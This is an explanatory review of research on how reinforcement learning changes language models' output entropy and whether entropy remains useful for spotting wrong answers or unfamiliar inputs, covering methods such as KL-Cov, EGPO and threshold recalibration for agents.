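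Cui and colleagues' own remedy, KL-Cov, penalises large changes to the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for a training library, this kept entropy more than ten times higher than ordinary GRPO did at its plateau. The average score also rose, from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter one. The curve therefore seems to describe training without such intervention, not a limit on what a model can achieve at a given entropy.

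More entropy isn't always better. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) found that performance was best at an intermediate level. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), the GTPO method drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the larger of two models still solved 71.0% of 500 mathematics problems. The paper calls the overall level of entropy an "ambiguous diagnostic". Jin and colleagues found that a model trained on 616 selected problems ended with about a fifth of the entropy of one trained on the full set of about 17,000, but had slightly higher average accuracy in mathematics.

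Entropy can even rise during GRPO. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) trained agents to work in a computer terminal. Before reinforcement learning, some agents learned only to imitate commands, while others also learned to predict the terminal's output. The smaller agents of each kind began GRPO with similar entropy. Entropy fell and only partly recovered in the one trained only to imitate, but rose late in training in the one that also learned to predict output, which solved more tasks.

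The researchers then raised the first agent's sampling temperature until its average entropy matched the second's. Its success rates changed by at most 0.7 percentage points. The second agent had kept more entropy at particular places, such as command arguments and file paths, whereas a higher temperature flattens the probability distribution at every choice. Two agents with the same average entropy can therefore be uncertain about different decisions.

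### Whether the remaining entropy is still informative

A drop in entropy does not necessarily make a detector worse. If reinforcement learning divided every entropy value by four, the questions would keep the same ranking and the AUROC would not change. The developer would only need to set a new threshold. The detector becomes less reliable if entropy falls by a larger factor on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones, or if entropy becomes as low for wrong answers as for correct ones.

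Jin and colleagues found some evidence of the second problem when they compared the average log-probability per token of correct and incorrect answers. Before GRPO, the model generally gave correct answers higher probabilities. Afterward, the probabilities of both had risen and the gap between them had narrowed. Rewarding low entropy made the problem worse, and an entropy bonus reduced it.

The narrower gap doesn't show how much detection suffered. Log-probabilities cannot exceed zero, so both groups move towards the same limit as a model becomes more certain. If the averages go from −0.30 and −0.50 to −0.06 and −0.10, the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.04, but the answers could still rank in the same order. Comparing AUROC before and after training would show how much detection changed.

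A model's entropy on the words of a prompt may help to identify unfamiliar kinds of task, but not which questions the model will get wrong. Jin and colleagues also measured this entropy during mathematical training. It fell more on competition problems, the kind of text the training covered, than on unrelated instructions. But it barely predicted whether the model would answer a problem correctly, with an average rank correlation of 0.07.

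Rewarding a model only for confidence can eventually make it less accurate. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models with rewards based only on the certainty of their own output. Most of the untuned models improved for about 20 steps, then declined until they performed worse than before training. Words such as "but" and "wait" became rarer. These words often have high entropy because they mark points where the reasoning could change direction, so some of the lost uncertainty had been useful.

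Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Know What You Know*, try to connect entropy to correctness during training. Their method, EGPO, estimates the entropy Hᵢ of each answer from the probabilities of its tokens. It then weights the update for that answer by approximately

wᵢ = H̄ / Hᵢ

where H̄ is the average for all the answers to the same problem. A correct answer never gets a weight below 1, and a wrong answer never gets one above 1. If the average is 0.4, a correct answer with an entropy of 0.2 gets a weight of 2, so training reinforces it twice as strongly. A wrong answer with an entropy of 0.2 gets a weight of 1, and one with an entropy of 0.8 gets 0.5.

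This rule penalises confident mistakes more than hesitant ones, which should help entropy separate right answers from wrong ones. If every answer to a problem is wrong, they all score the same, so the model learns nothing from them under ordinary GRPO. EGPO still penalises them, and penalises the confident ones most. If some answers are correct, EGPO doesn't penalise confident mistakes more than GRPO would, but it reinforces confident correct answers more strongly, which may lower entropy further. Zhao and colleagues emphasise improved reasoning performance, which can rise without entropy becoming a better warning.

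### Entropy as a check on language-model agents

*ExpSeek* (2026) describes an experimental web agent that uses the entropy of its output to decide when to seek guidance drawn from past experience. This guidance replaces the human help used in KnowNo. The paper is academic research on improving task performance. Neither it nor the training studies, which mostly treat entropy as a means of exploration, documents a developer using entropy to stop a released agent or hand control to a person. Establishing whether any developer does this would require evidence from system cards and safety reports, in which developers describe how they test and safeguard released models.

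A developer who used an entropy threshold to flag unfamiliar inputs would have to recalibrate it after each round of reinforcement learning. Suppose a threshold of 0.8 nats flags 5% of an agent's familiar decisions. If further training reduces every entropy by 73%, a decision that scored 2 nats will now score 0.54 and no longer trigger the alarm. Resetting the threshold to 0.22 would restore the old false-alarm and detection rates. If entropy had instead fallen by a different proportion on unfamiliar inputs, the reset would restore only the false-alarm rate.
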